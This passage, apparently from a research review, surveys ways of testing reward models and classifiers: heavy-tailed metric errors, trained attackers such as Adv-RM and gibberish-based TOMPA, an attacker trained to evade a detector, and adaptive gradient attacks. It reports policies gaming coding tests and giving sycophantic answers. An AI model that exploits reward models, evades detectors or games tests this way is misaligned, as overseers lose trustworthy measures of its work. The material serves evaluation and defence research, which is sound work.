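The method reduced the testing needed to find a failure far more than the testing needed to estimate the failure rate, because a search can stop after one example, whereas an estimate has to cover every common kind of failure. The method also assumes that the finished agent fails in ways similar to its weaker versions. A policy that learned a new kind of exploit late in training would violate this assumption. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest running random tests alongside the predictor, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

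### Light and heavy tails in the metric's error

A safety metric's error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error grows, as it does under a power law. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the metric's scores are heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average scores with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

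Such a policy produces an extremely overrated output on rare occasions and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Suppose it produces outputs with an error above 10,000 once in every thousand replies, which adds at least 10 points to its average score. The KL cost depends on how rare these outputs were to begin with:

- Heavy tail: if the base probability of an error above t is t⁻³, these outputs originally had a probability of 10⁻¹². The KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats.
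- Light tail: if the base probability is e⁻ᵗ, they originally had a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The same change costs about 10 nats.

With the heavy tail, the policy could instead produce errors above a million, once in every 100,000 replies. This would raise the average score by the same amount with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. A KL penalty would have little effect on either policy, and the average gold score would barely move from its starting level. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". A tester who read 1,000 replies from the second policy would have about a 1% chance of seeing one of the overrated outputs.

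Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are also independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, weakening the KL penalty leads to ever higher quality, provided quality has no upper limit.

They then used two open reward models to score random text and, for one of them, text from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, although one was ambiguous. Because sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, they also ran a gradient-guided search for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats, while raising the average score by less than 0.03 points.

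A stronger search might still find a heavy tail. Light tails alone also don't make a metric safe, because the proof requires errors to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think this condition fails in practice, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

### Tail calibration in best-of-n selection

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, check the relation between score and quality directly. They rank the outputs for each prompt by score, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the average true reward at rank u. The average true reward under best-of-n is then

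V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du.

At n = 64, nearly half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of scores. The paper's main statistic, *tail excess*, is the average true reward of outputs in a top range of score ranks minus the average over all outputs. If it is negative, the outputs in that range are worse on average than a random pick.

Their main theoretical results assume that true reward is bounded and that the metric adds an error independent of it. As n grows, the true reward of best-of-n approaches the highest possible value if the errors are normally distributed. It levels off above the starting average if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, and eventually returns to that average if they are heavy-tailed. If the errors are not independent and are largest for the worst outputs, best-of-n can do worse than random selection even when the errors are normally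 distributed.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. Six of the 65 model-task combinations had a negative tail excess, all in code generation. With Eurus-RM-7B, for example, the share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32.

The researchers also calculated tail excess and chose a cap on n using half of the data, then used the other half to check whether the cap helped. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, tail excess scored 0.983 at predicting where a cap would help. The metric's ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.972, and the difference was not statistically significant. Tail excess has the advantage of being tied to a particular range of n. In the six combinations with a negative tail excess, the caps raised accuracy by an average of about 9 percentage points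 over n = 32.

Tail excess cannot replace gold measurements because calculating it requires them. A statistic based only on the spread of the top scores did worse than chance, at 0.355, because good and bad outputs can produce the same spread. Gui and colleagues also warn that the diagnostic could help someone optimize against a weak reward model. They therefore present it as a pre-deployment check that requires independent verification of the true outcomes.

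### Where extrapolation stops

Extrapolation relies on the unsampled part of the tail following the same pattern as the sampled part. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the average reward of best-of-n by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the reward's full range. For a defect in the top millionth, that limit is 0.1% at n = 1,000. Two metrics could give almost identical results at every n a tester tried and then diverge, so the researchers advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of outputs sampled. Jones and colleagues successfully forecast particular model behaviors well beyond their samples, but that is weak evidence that the errors of a metric can be forecast the same way.

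Search has different weaknesses. As Jones and colleagues point out, it can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and it can miss others by looking in the wrong place. But a failure that is rare under the base policy can still do harm once something optimizes against the metric. Suppose a reward model gives its top score to any reply containing a certain meaningless string, and the base policy writes this string once in 10⁴⁰ replies. No feasible sample would contain the string, and a line fitted to the ten highest scores would not reveal it. An importance sampler that did find it would correctly estimate its rate as negligible. Yet a search with access to the reward model's gradients might find the string without sampling from the base policy at all.

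## Attacker models trained against reward models

An attacker model is a language model that a tester trains with reinforcement learning to produce exploits. Its training differs from ordinary training mainly in the reward, which should depend on the output being bad as well as on its metric score. Ordinary training rewards any output with a high score, so a policy that raises its score with good outputs gains nothing by looking for bad ones.

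Ideally, training would reward the attacker for outputs with a high metric score and a low gold score. Gold scores take too long to obtain during training, so researchers use a faster signal that an output is bad. They have tried classifiers, second reward models, and set-ups in which almost everything the attacker writes is nonsense. The choice of signal largely determines which exploits the search can find.

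### Sampling and trained attackers in 2022

Red teaming means probing a system for failures. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared sampling and training as ways to automate it. They tested a chatbot with 280 billion parameters rather than a metric. A second model of the same size generated questions to draw out offensive replies, and a classifier labeled which replies were offensive.

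The researchers first sampled 500,000 questions from the untrained attacker, and 18,444 of them led to an offensive reply. They then trained the attacker on the classifier's score, with KL penalties of different strengths. The table also includes questions that paid human adversaries wrote for an earlier dataset. The overlap score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the questions share more wording.

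| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 |
| Training, strong KL penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Training, medium KL penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| Training, weak KL penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 |

With the weakest penalty, the attacker succeeded about 11 times as often as sampling, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". A typical question was what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Some sampled questions of this kind had also drawn offensive replies, so training mainly taught the attacker to trigger a failure that sampling had also found, but much more often.

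Later work confirms that training an attacker narrows its search. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker with 14 billion parameters against a smaller chat model and retrained the chat model on the successful attacks. Tava measured variety by converting the attacks on each harmful request into vectors that represent their meaning and averaging the distances between them. After 24 updates, the attackers in three separate runs kept 61% to 63% of their original variety, while their success rate against the original chat model had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

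In two of the runs, variety first rose to 141% and 166% of its starting value before falling, but only about 4% of attacks succeeded at that stage of training, compared with about 40% at the end. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a smaller difference in the same direction, with successful attacks sampled from an untrained model slightly more varied, on average, than those of the best trained attackers. A trained attacker can therefore show that a failure exists and can become common, but the number of distinct failures it finds is a poor estimate of how many there are.

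### The Adv-RM objective

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained attackers against reward models with a method they call Adv-RM. It uses two reward models. R₁ is the target, and R₂ is a second model whose low scores serve as the sign that an output is bad. The researchers put both on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a response y, the attacker receives

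- R₁(y) − λR₂(y), if R₁(y) is above a threshold T
- R₁(y) − C, otherwise.

The threshold T is the average score that R₁ gives to the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The constant C ensures that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The weight λ is usually greater than 1, and the researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12.

With λ = 10 and T = 0, a good response that scores 2 with both models earns the attacker 2 − 20 = −18, while a bad response that scores 1 with R₁ and −2 with R₂ earns 1 + 20 = 21. Ordinary training against R₁ would favor the good response, which has the higher R₁ score, but Adv-RM strongly favors the bad one. With a weight this large, the attacker is rewarded mostly for text that R₂ scores very low, and the threshold restricts it to text that R₁ still scores above average.

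Bukharin and colleagues first considered rewarding disagreement alone. However, two models can disagree about a response that both score highly, if one score is much higher than the other, and such a response is probably good. Giving R₂ a large negative weight steers the attacker away from these responses.

A second reward model is informative because two models with similar training tend to agree on familiar responses, while their scores for unfamiliar ones depend more on chance differences in training. The researchers tested how well disagreement indicates quality in a synthetic experiment with a gold reward model. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was only −0.05 on ordinary responses, but −0.70 on the attacker's responses, where the disagreement was much larger. Large disagreement is a useful sign of a bad response, but small differences in disagreement are mostly noise.

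### Adv-RM against ordinary training

The synthetic experiment followed the design of Gao and colleagues. A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold scores, and R₁ and R₂ were 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in the order of their training data. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary policy against R₁ for three times the number of steps that gave the best gold score. An attack succeeded if R₁ scored it higher than another response and the gold model scored it lower than that response.

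On test prompts, the ordinary policy succeeded 7.6% of the time and the Adv-RM attacker 100% of the time. Under a stricter criterion, a response had to score above average with R₁ and at least 1.96 standard deviations below average with the gold model. The ordinary policy met this criterion 1.3% of the time and the attacker 100% of the time. Many of the ordinary policy's responses were still good, with small oddities such as excessive formatting. So ordinary training produced few clear exploits even when it continued well past its best point, although R₁ had many that a different objective could reach.

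Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models and asked four people to compare the responses. The raters judged about 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced each response. The table shows how often they preferred the response that the targeted reward model had scored lower.

| Target | Ordinary training | Adv-RM attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20% | 100% |
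| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 79% |

Even the figures for ordinary training may overstate how often it found serious exploits. A baseline that only replaced words with synonyms succeeded 13% to 20% of the time against the same targets, and the researchers note that two similar responses can meet the criterion by chance. Language-model judges gave different success rates from the human raters, in one case far lower.

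The attacker found a different weakness in each target. Skywork gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to responses without punctuation. There was some weak transfer of exploits involving the attacks on Skywork, but none between the two Nemotron models. A tester therefore cannot show that a reward model is robust by checking it against exploits found in another, and has to run a new search for each target.

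### What explains the difference

The attacker has information from a second model, R₂, that the ordinary policy lacks. R₂ was the 70-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron model in the attacks on Skywork and Nemotron 340B, and an in-house model in the attack on Llama-Nemotron. In the synthetic experiment, the researchers also generated four attacks per prompt and kept the one with the largest disagreement. The gap between 7.6% and 100% therefore combines the effects of a new objective, a second model and an extra selection step.

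An ablation, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, gives some idea of their relative importance. These figures use the strict criterion on training prompts:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full Adv-RM | 92.9% |
| Without filtering | 73.3% |
| With equal weights for R₁ and R₂ | 16.4% |
| Without the threshold | 0% |
| Ordinary training | 2.9% |

Filtering accounts for about 20 percentage points. The version with equal weights also uses R₂ but succeeds far less often than the full version, so access to R₂ is not enough by itself. Removing the threshold probably fails because the attacker can then earn a large reward with text that both models score poorly. In the synthetic experiment, R₂ was no better than R₁ and was trained on the same data, so it could help only because its errors were partly different.

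The experiment did not include best-of-n selection with Adv-RM's own reward, which would be a useful control. A tester would sample from the base policy, discard outputs below the threshold and keep the one with the highest R₁ − λR₂. Both methods would then use the same reward information, so any remaining difference would come from training the attacker. Without this control, the experiment shows that Adv-RM is a much harsher test than ordinary training, but sampling might be able to find the same exploits.

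Training the attacker and ordinary policy training each took around 12 hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, or 192 processor-hours. By comparison, the best-of-12,500 experiment by Coste and colleagues used about 700 hours on the same type of processor, although with different models and 1,000 prompts. Once trained, an attacker can generate exploits for new prompts without further training. A tester needs access to a suitable second model for this kind of search, but not an unusually large amount of compute.

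Using R₂ as a sign of quality lets the attacker exploit R₂ as well, because a good response that R₂ wrongly scores very low would earn a high reward. This may account for some of the failed attacks in the human evaluation, where 17% of the responses against Llama-Nemotron and 21% of those against Nemotron 340B did not count as successes. The method can also miss exploits, because the attacker is not rewarded for producing a bad response that both models score highly. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It is most serious when R₁ and R₂ share training data, because both may have learned the same mistaken preference, such as a preference for long answers.

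Attackers trained against chat models have a similar problem. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026), an attacker trained only on its measured success rate earned increasing rewards while its prompts stopped including the harmful request they were meant to make. One prompt was meant to obtain a social security number but contained only formatting rules, and the evaluator still counted it as a success. By contrast, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports little reward hacking when attackers received detailed instructions and varied judges scored them. Earlier attempts with one goal and one automatic detector had produced more.

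### Exploits that are bad by construction

Another approach is to set up the search so that nearly all its outputs are bad. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) does this for reward models that score each step of a solution. A generator changes a correct reasoning step into an incorrect one, and it wins if the reward model still labels the step correct. This works for reasoning because the validity of a step has a definite answer, which the quality of a summary usually does not.

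For open-ended responses, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used a policy trained on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write responses people reject. Their program builds a response one token at a time, choosing from the policy's most likely tokens the one with the best combination of reward score and likelihood. The policy keeps the response bad but readable, while the reward model steers it toward a high score. This search requires no attacker training beyond the reversed policy.

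Pathmanathan and Huang also tried two simpler methods, making random changes to the text and prompting a language model to alter particular attributes. Both found bad responses that the reward model scored too highly. The guided search was clearly better only at finding good responses that scored too low, which are errors but not exploits. The study used a reward model with 7 billion parameters and one round of sampling per example, so the result may not apply to stronger models. Still, it suggests that testers should try simpler methods before training an attacker.

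In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) made outputs bad by scrambling them. Language models represent each token by a number, and different models number their tokens differently. In one version of the attack, called TOMPA, the attacker writes a response with one model's numbering and a program decodes it with another's, which turns ordinary sentences into fragments of unrelated words, symbols and code. In the other version, the program shuffles a single model's numbering at random and keeps that order fixed. The target reward model scores the scrambled text, and reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker to raise that score. The attack uses no second reward model and no KL penalty.

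The main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. Zhang and colleagues generated eight responses to each of 100 prompts and counted how many scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Source of text | Average score | Scored above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
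| Attacker, different numbering | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Attacker, shuffled numbering | 43.8 | 100% |

The attacks also worked against a similar reward model built on Qwen, with success rates of 97.9% and 92.9%, compared with 1% for random tokens. The target's high scores therefore depend on particular patterns rather than on nonsense in general, and in one case they also depend on length. When the researchers cut the responses from the different-numbering attack from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, the average score fell from above 30 to about 7, so someone who examined only shorter pieces of these responses would have thought them harmless.

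However, random tokens are a much weaker baseline than best-of-n selection because they involve no optimization. The untrained attacker's results are more informative. With shuffled numbering, its responses scored −18.2 on average, but 9 of the 800 still beat GPT-5's answer. If the success rate were about 1.1% on every prompt, best-of-100 would find a success for 68% of prompts, and best-of-400 for 99%. But the nine successes may have come from only two or three prompts where GPT-5's answer scored unusually low, in which case more sampling would help much less. Zhang and colleagues did not run best-of-n, so it remains unknown how much more often training beats GPT-5's answer than sampling does. In raw score, training clearly went much further, raising the average from −18.2 to 43.8.

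Adv-RM's attacker mostly writes recognizable text, though some of it is broken, whereas TOMPA produces strings that a normal policy would almost never write. How much these strings matter depends on whether an optimizer in real use could find them.

### An attacker that evades a detector

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained an attacker, called the Hacker, together with a detector, called the Auditor. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker's training maximizes

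reward model's score + λ log A − β × KL from the starting model.

Log A is close to zero when the Auditor assigns a high probability that a response is genuine, and strongly negative when that probability is near zero. The KL penalty discourages the kind of gibberish that TOMPA finds. As the Hacker learns to avoid detection, the Auditor trains on the Hacker's newer responses and on older ones it had missed.

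The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but not all high-scoring responses are exploits. Beigi and colleagues select the Hacker's responses that score above the human-preferred answer and whose activations look unlike a genuine improvement. They compare how activations change from the rejected answer to the Hacker's response with how they change from the rejected answer to the preferred one. If the two changes point in different directions, the response is more likely to count as an exploit. The selection requires no new human labels.

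The tests covered three kinds of exploit: sycophancy (dropping a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length, and gaming coding tasks by writing the expected outputs into the program or altering the tests. Near the top of its range, the reward model's score alone did not distinguish exploits from good responses. Of the coding responses that scored above 0.85, 303 were exploits and 2 were genuine. On a separate balanced set of 1,000 high-scoring responses, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for good responses and 0.89 for exploits. The Auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for good responses and 0.21 for exploits.

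A good response with a high score would satisfy the Hacker's objective, so the Hacker is closer to an ordinary policy with an added reward for avoiding detection. This may explain why it did not produce exploits more often than ordinary training. A Hacker trained on all three tasks gave sycophantic answers 68.9% of the time and gamed 59.7% of coding tasks, compared with 72.4% and 61.3% for policies trained with ordinary PPO. The Hacker's task was harder because the Auditor penalized the exploits it recognized. But ordinary training was already enough to test whether the reward model had exploits this common.

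Exploitative behavior can also spread between tasks. Training a Hacker only on coding tasks raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised the rate of coding exploits from 4.2% to 28.3%. Bukharin and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer, in which the same text had to fool another reward model. A specific exploit may fail against a new target even though the attacker's tendency to exploit carries over to new tasks.

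### Retraining on the exploits

Developers can use an attacker's output to repair a reward model. Adv-RM pairs each exploit with an above-average response from the starting model and labels the exploit as the worse of the two. It adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and trains a new reward model from scratch. People don't check the labels, because most attacks succeed. Adv-RM then attacks the new model and repeats the process.

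A policy trained in the ordinary way against the repaired reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as one trained against a conventional reward model. This stability was the main benefit. In the synthetic experiment, the best gold score reached during training improved only slightly, and the average RewardBench score rose from 83.3 to 84.0. A simpler method, which adds comparisons with random responses to other prompts, was a strong competitor, but its training was less stable than Adv-RM's. Two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 A100 hours in total, compared with 224 for the conventional procedure.

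Adding more than about 1,000 exploit pairs to the reward model's training data made the trained policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted because the exploits were too alike. If so, the loss of variety that Perez and colleagues saw in red-team questions can also limit how much new exploits help to fix a reward model, since many versions of one exploit teach it little about others.

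After two rounds, the attack no longer worked and the researchers stopped. The reward model had become resistant to the search that produced its new training data, but other exploits may have remained. Adv-RM cannot find exploits that R₁ and R₂ both miss, and a search that started from different text or used a different sign of quality might find more.

Beigi and colleagues found some evidence that exploits remain. They used Adv-RM as one of their baselines and trained ordinary policies against the repaired reward model. They also retrained a reward model on the exploits their own Hacker had found, and tested a third approach that keeps the original reward model but multiplies its score by a power of the Auditor's confidence. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B, and lower is better in every row.

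| Measure | Starting model | Ordinary PPO | Adv-RM | Retrained on Hacker's exploits | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Gamed coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM removed a substantial share of the exploitation, but policies given ordinary training still gamed more than a third of the coding tasks. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models had learned from the same data. The Hacker's exploits were somewhat better training data, perhaps because they were closer to what an ordinary policy would write. Both forms of retraining did worse than the Auditor, which checks every response during policy training.

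The Auditor requires access to the reward model's activations, and it transfers poorly between some kinds of exploit. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length scored 0.75 to 0.77 at detecting the other (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only 0.55 to 0.62 when either its training or its test involved coding. Beigi and colleagues also freeze the Auditor before policy training begins, arguing that ordinary training exerts less pressure than the Hacker did. That argument does not apply to a new attacker trained against the frozen Auditor and reward model together.

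## Gradient attacks and adaptive attacks on classifiers

A tester designs an adaptive attack after a defense is final, using knowledge of how the defense works. Image classifiers have the longest record of such attacks. Researchers have repeatedly published defenses that withstood every test in the original paper but that others soon broke with stronger tests. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) reported that this had happened to most published defenses.

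The failures, called adversarial examples, are slightly altered images that a classifier mislabels even though it labeled the originals correctly. Usually, each pixel value may change by at most a fixed amount, ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories, ε is typically 8 out of 255 brightness levels, which people barely notice. A change that small doesn't alter what the image shows, so the original label remains correct and testers need no new gold measurement. They report *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

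### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ)) ).

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and L is a loss that grows as the classifier's support for the correct label falls. The gradient ∇L shows how changing each pixel affects the loss, and the sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves up or down by the step size α. The projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

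For example, an image has two pixels, both at 0.50, and a classifier is correct when the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.3 is positive. The score starts at 0.20. The loss L is minus the score, the limit on each pixel's change is ε = 0.05, and the step size is α = 0.03. The gradient of L is (−3, 2), so the attack lowers the first pixel and raises the second. After one step the image is (0.47, 0.53) and the score is 0.05. The second step moves the image to (0.44, 0.56), which is outside the limit, so the projection moves it back to (0.45, 0.55). The score there is −0.05, so the classifier is wrong.

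Random trials would also work in this example, because about 2% of the allowed points are misclassified, but they become impractical as the number of pixels grows. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each has equal weight in the score, an attack that follows the gradient adds up 3,072 small effects in the same direction. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their typical total is about √3,072, or 55, times a single effect. If a misclassification requires half of the largest possible shift in the score, a random trial has a less than 10⁻¹⁶⁶ chance of causing one.

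Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this kind of argument to explain why adversarial examples exist. They also trained a handwritten-digit classifier on randomly altered images, but it still misclassified 86% to 90% of digits under a one-step gradient attack, about the same as without such training. Training on images generated by the attack reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

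*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers withstand random noise roughly √d times larger than the smallest harmful change, where d is the number of input dimensions. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only gently. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that real networks are less linear along the gradient than in random directions. The linear argument therefore explains why gradient attacks outperform random noise better than it explains why adversarial examples exist.

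Because networks are not linear, the gradient changes as the input changes, so several small steps work better than one large one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes such small steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked images, to train a CIFAR-10 classifier against PGD. Its accuracy was 87.3% on ordinary images, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and always reached similar losses. This suggested that the attacks PGD found were close to the worst possible, although they acknowledged that isolated, much worse points could exist.

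### Broken gradients

PGD needs a useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. Each was presented as robust to attackers with full access to the classifier, but none came with a mathematical proof of robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design denied attackers a usable gradient. The paper's attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

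| Defense | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding pixels as rows of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches and similar changes | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image toward more typical ones (PixelDefend) | 46% | 9% |

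The two-pixel classifier shows why a broken gradient does not protect a classifier. Suppose it output only +1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one. It would label every image as before and would still misclassify (0.45, 0.55). But tiny changes to the pixels would almost never change the output, so the gradient would be zero nearly everywhere. PGD would not move and would miss the failures, though other methods could still find them.

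Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which defenses broke the gradient, and had a remedy for each:

- A step such as rounding has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the defense normally but computes the gradient as if a smooth approximation had replaced that step.
- Random changes to the image or network make any single gradient unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The designers of the resizing defense had dismissed a broader attack on its randomness as "computationally impossible".
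- A long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the chain.

The two defenses that did not obfuscate gradients held up against attack. One was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy. Adding the ones-and-zeros encoding lowered that to 30%, because adversarial training needs a good attack to supply its training images and the encoding had weakened that attack.

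In the same year, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) described the problem in general terms in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The true risk is the average loss under the worst allowed change to each image. An attack finds at most that loss, so it can underestimate the risk but not overestimate it. They call the difference the model's *obscurity* to that attack. A low measured risk alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is robust or only obscure to the attack.

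An attack that needs no gradient can reveal weaknesses that a defense hides from gradient-based attacks. It compares scores at pairs of nearby random points and estimates a useful direction from the differences. One such attack reduced the accuracy of an image-denoising defense from 75% to zero.

### Random sampling as a check on the search

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a gradient attack is failing because the attack is flawed rather than because the classifier is robust. The simplest is that a tester who draws 100,000 or more random points within the allowed perturbation limit finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none. Two other signs are that a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, and that an attacker without access to the classifier's internals does better than one with access.

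Testers can also raise ε, the most that each pixel is allowed to change. The attack's success rate should rise with it and eventually reach 100%, because a large enough change can erase the picture. Mądry and colleagues cite a defense with a reported accuracy of 70% when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by 0.7. A change of little more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly gray, so a competent attack would have made the classifier no more accurate than random guessing.

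These checks can reveal a bad search, but a search that passes them may still miss adversarial examples. In high dimensions, random sampling usually finds no adversarial examples even when many exist, so if a gradient attack and random sampling both fail, that is weak evidence of robustness.

A successful attack by random sampling also needs explaining, because it may reflect randomness in the classifier itself. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tried random changes on a complicated digit classifier that had resisted PGD. After a few thousand trials, its accuracy fell below 50%. This happened because the classifier used random numbers internally and mislabeled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so anyone could have submitted the same image until it made a mistake. Averaging over more random draws would reduce this problem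 but slow classification.

### Defenses that had already faced adaptive attacks

Testing practices improved after these failures. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defense papers that included adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defenses with different designs, almost all of which had been tested against adaptive attacks in the original papers, and broke every one at least partly, using only known techniques.

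The k-winners-take-all defense keeps the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. This is meant to destroy the gradient, because even tiny changes to the image make the output jump. With ordinary PGD, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack found adversarial examples only by chance. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged gradients over 20,000 random points near the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the defense with adversarial training from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

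Another defense tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and checking how much the class scores changed. Its claimed detection rate was 71.4%. It could easily detect images from PGD, which were classified with unusually high confidence, and images from attacks that look for the smallest change, which were unusually sensitive to noise. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a changed image whose class scores matched those of an ordinary image from a different class. After they also averaged over the noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the images.

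The original attacks on this detector would have failed even with more steps. PGD raised the classifier's confidence in a wrong label, as intended, but this made the images easier to detect. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in several evaluations. The loss did not measure whether an attack succeeded, so even a perfect optimizer would have failed.

No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but later work on automated attack design, such as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), at least partly challenges this claim. A tester who only reuses an attack that broke an earlier defense has not run an adaptive test of the new one.

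### AutoAttack and the worst result per image

A standard test can still catch many errors. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that requires no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth is a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

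They ran the package on 49 published deterministic models and, in all but one case, obtained lower accuracy than the original paper reported. Accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for eight of those. For the remaining model, the result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts.

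The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 models under each attack. In the combined result, an image counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

| Model | PGD, usual loss | PGD, new loss | Smallest change | Random search | Combined | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues' model | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
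| k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

The attacks perform differently on each model. The adversarially trained model scores only three points below its published figure, and the gradient attacks give similar results on it. Atzmon and colleagues' model produces such large class scores that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. Dividing the scores by a constant makes PGD effective again without changing any predicted labels, and the new loss has this correction built in. Against k-winners-take-all, the smallest-change attack finds no adversarial examples, and random search beats every gradient attack, one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues describe.

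Combining results image by image is better than reporting only the most successful attack. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 5 out of ten and another on images 4 to 8. Each leaves an accuracy of 50%, but the classifier gets only images 9 and 10 right under both, so the combined accuracy is 20%. A real attacker could try both attacks on each image and keep whichever worked. One misclassified version of an image within the limit shows that the classifier can fail on that image, even if other attacks on it fail.

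Testing classifiers with random components requires more care, since the best of many attempts may have succeeded by chance. For these classifiers, Croce and Hein chose the attack that did best on average over five runs for each image.

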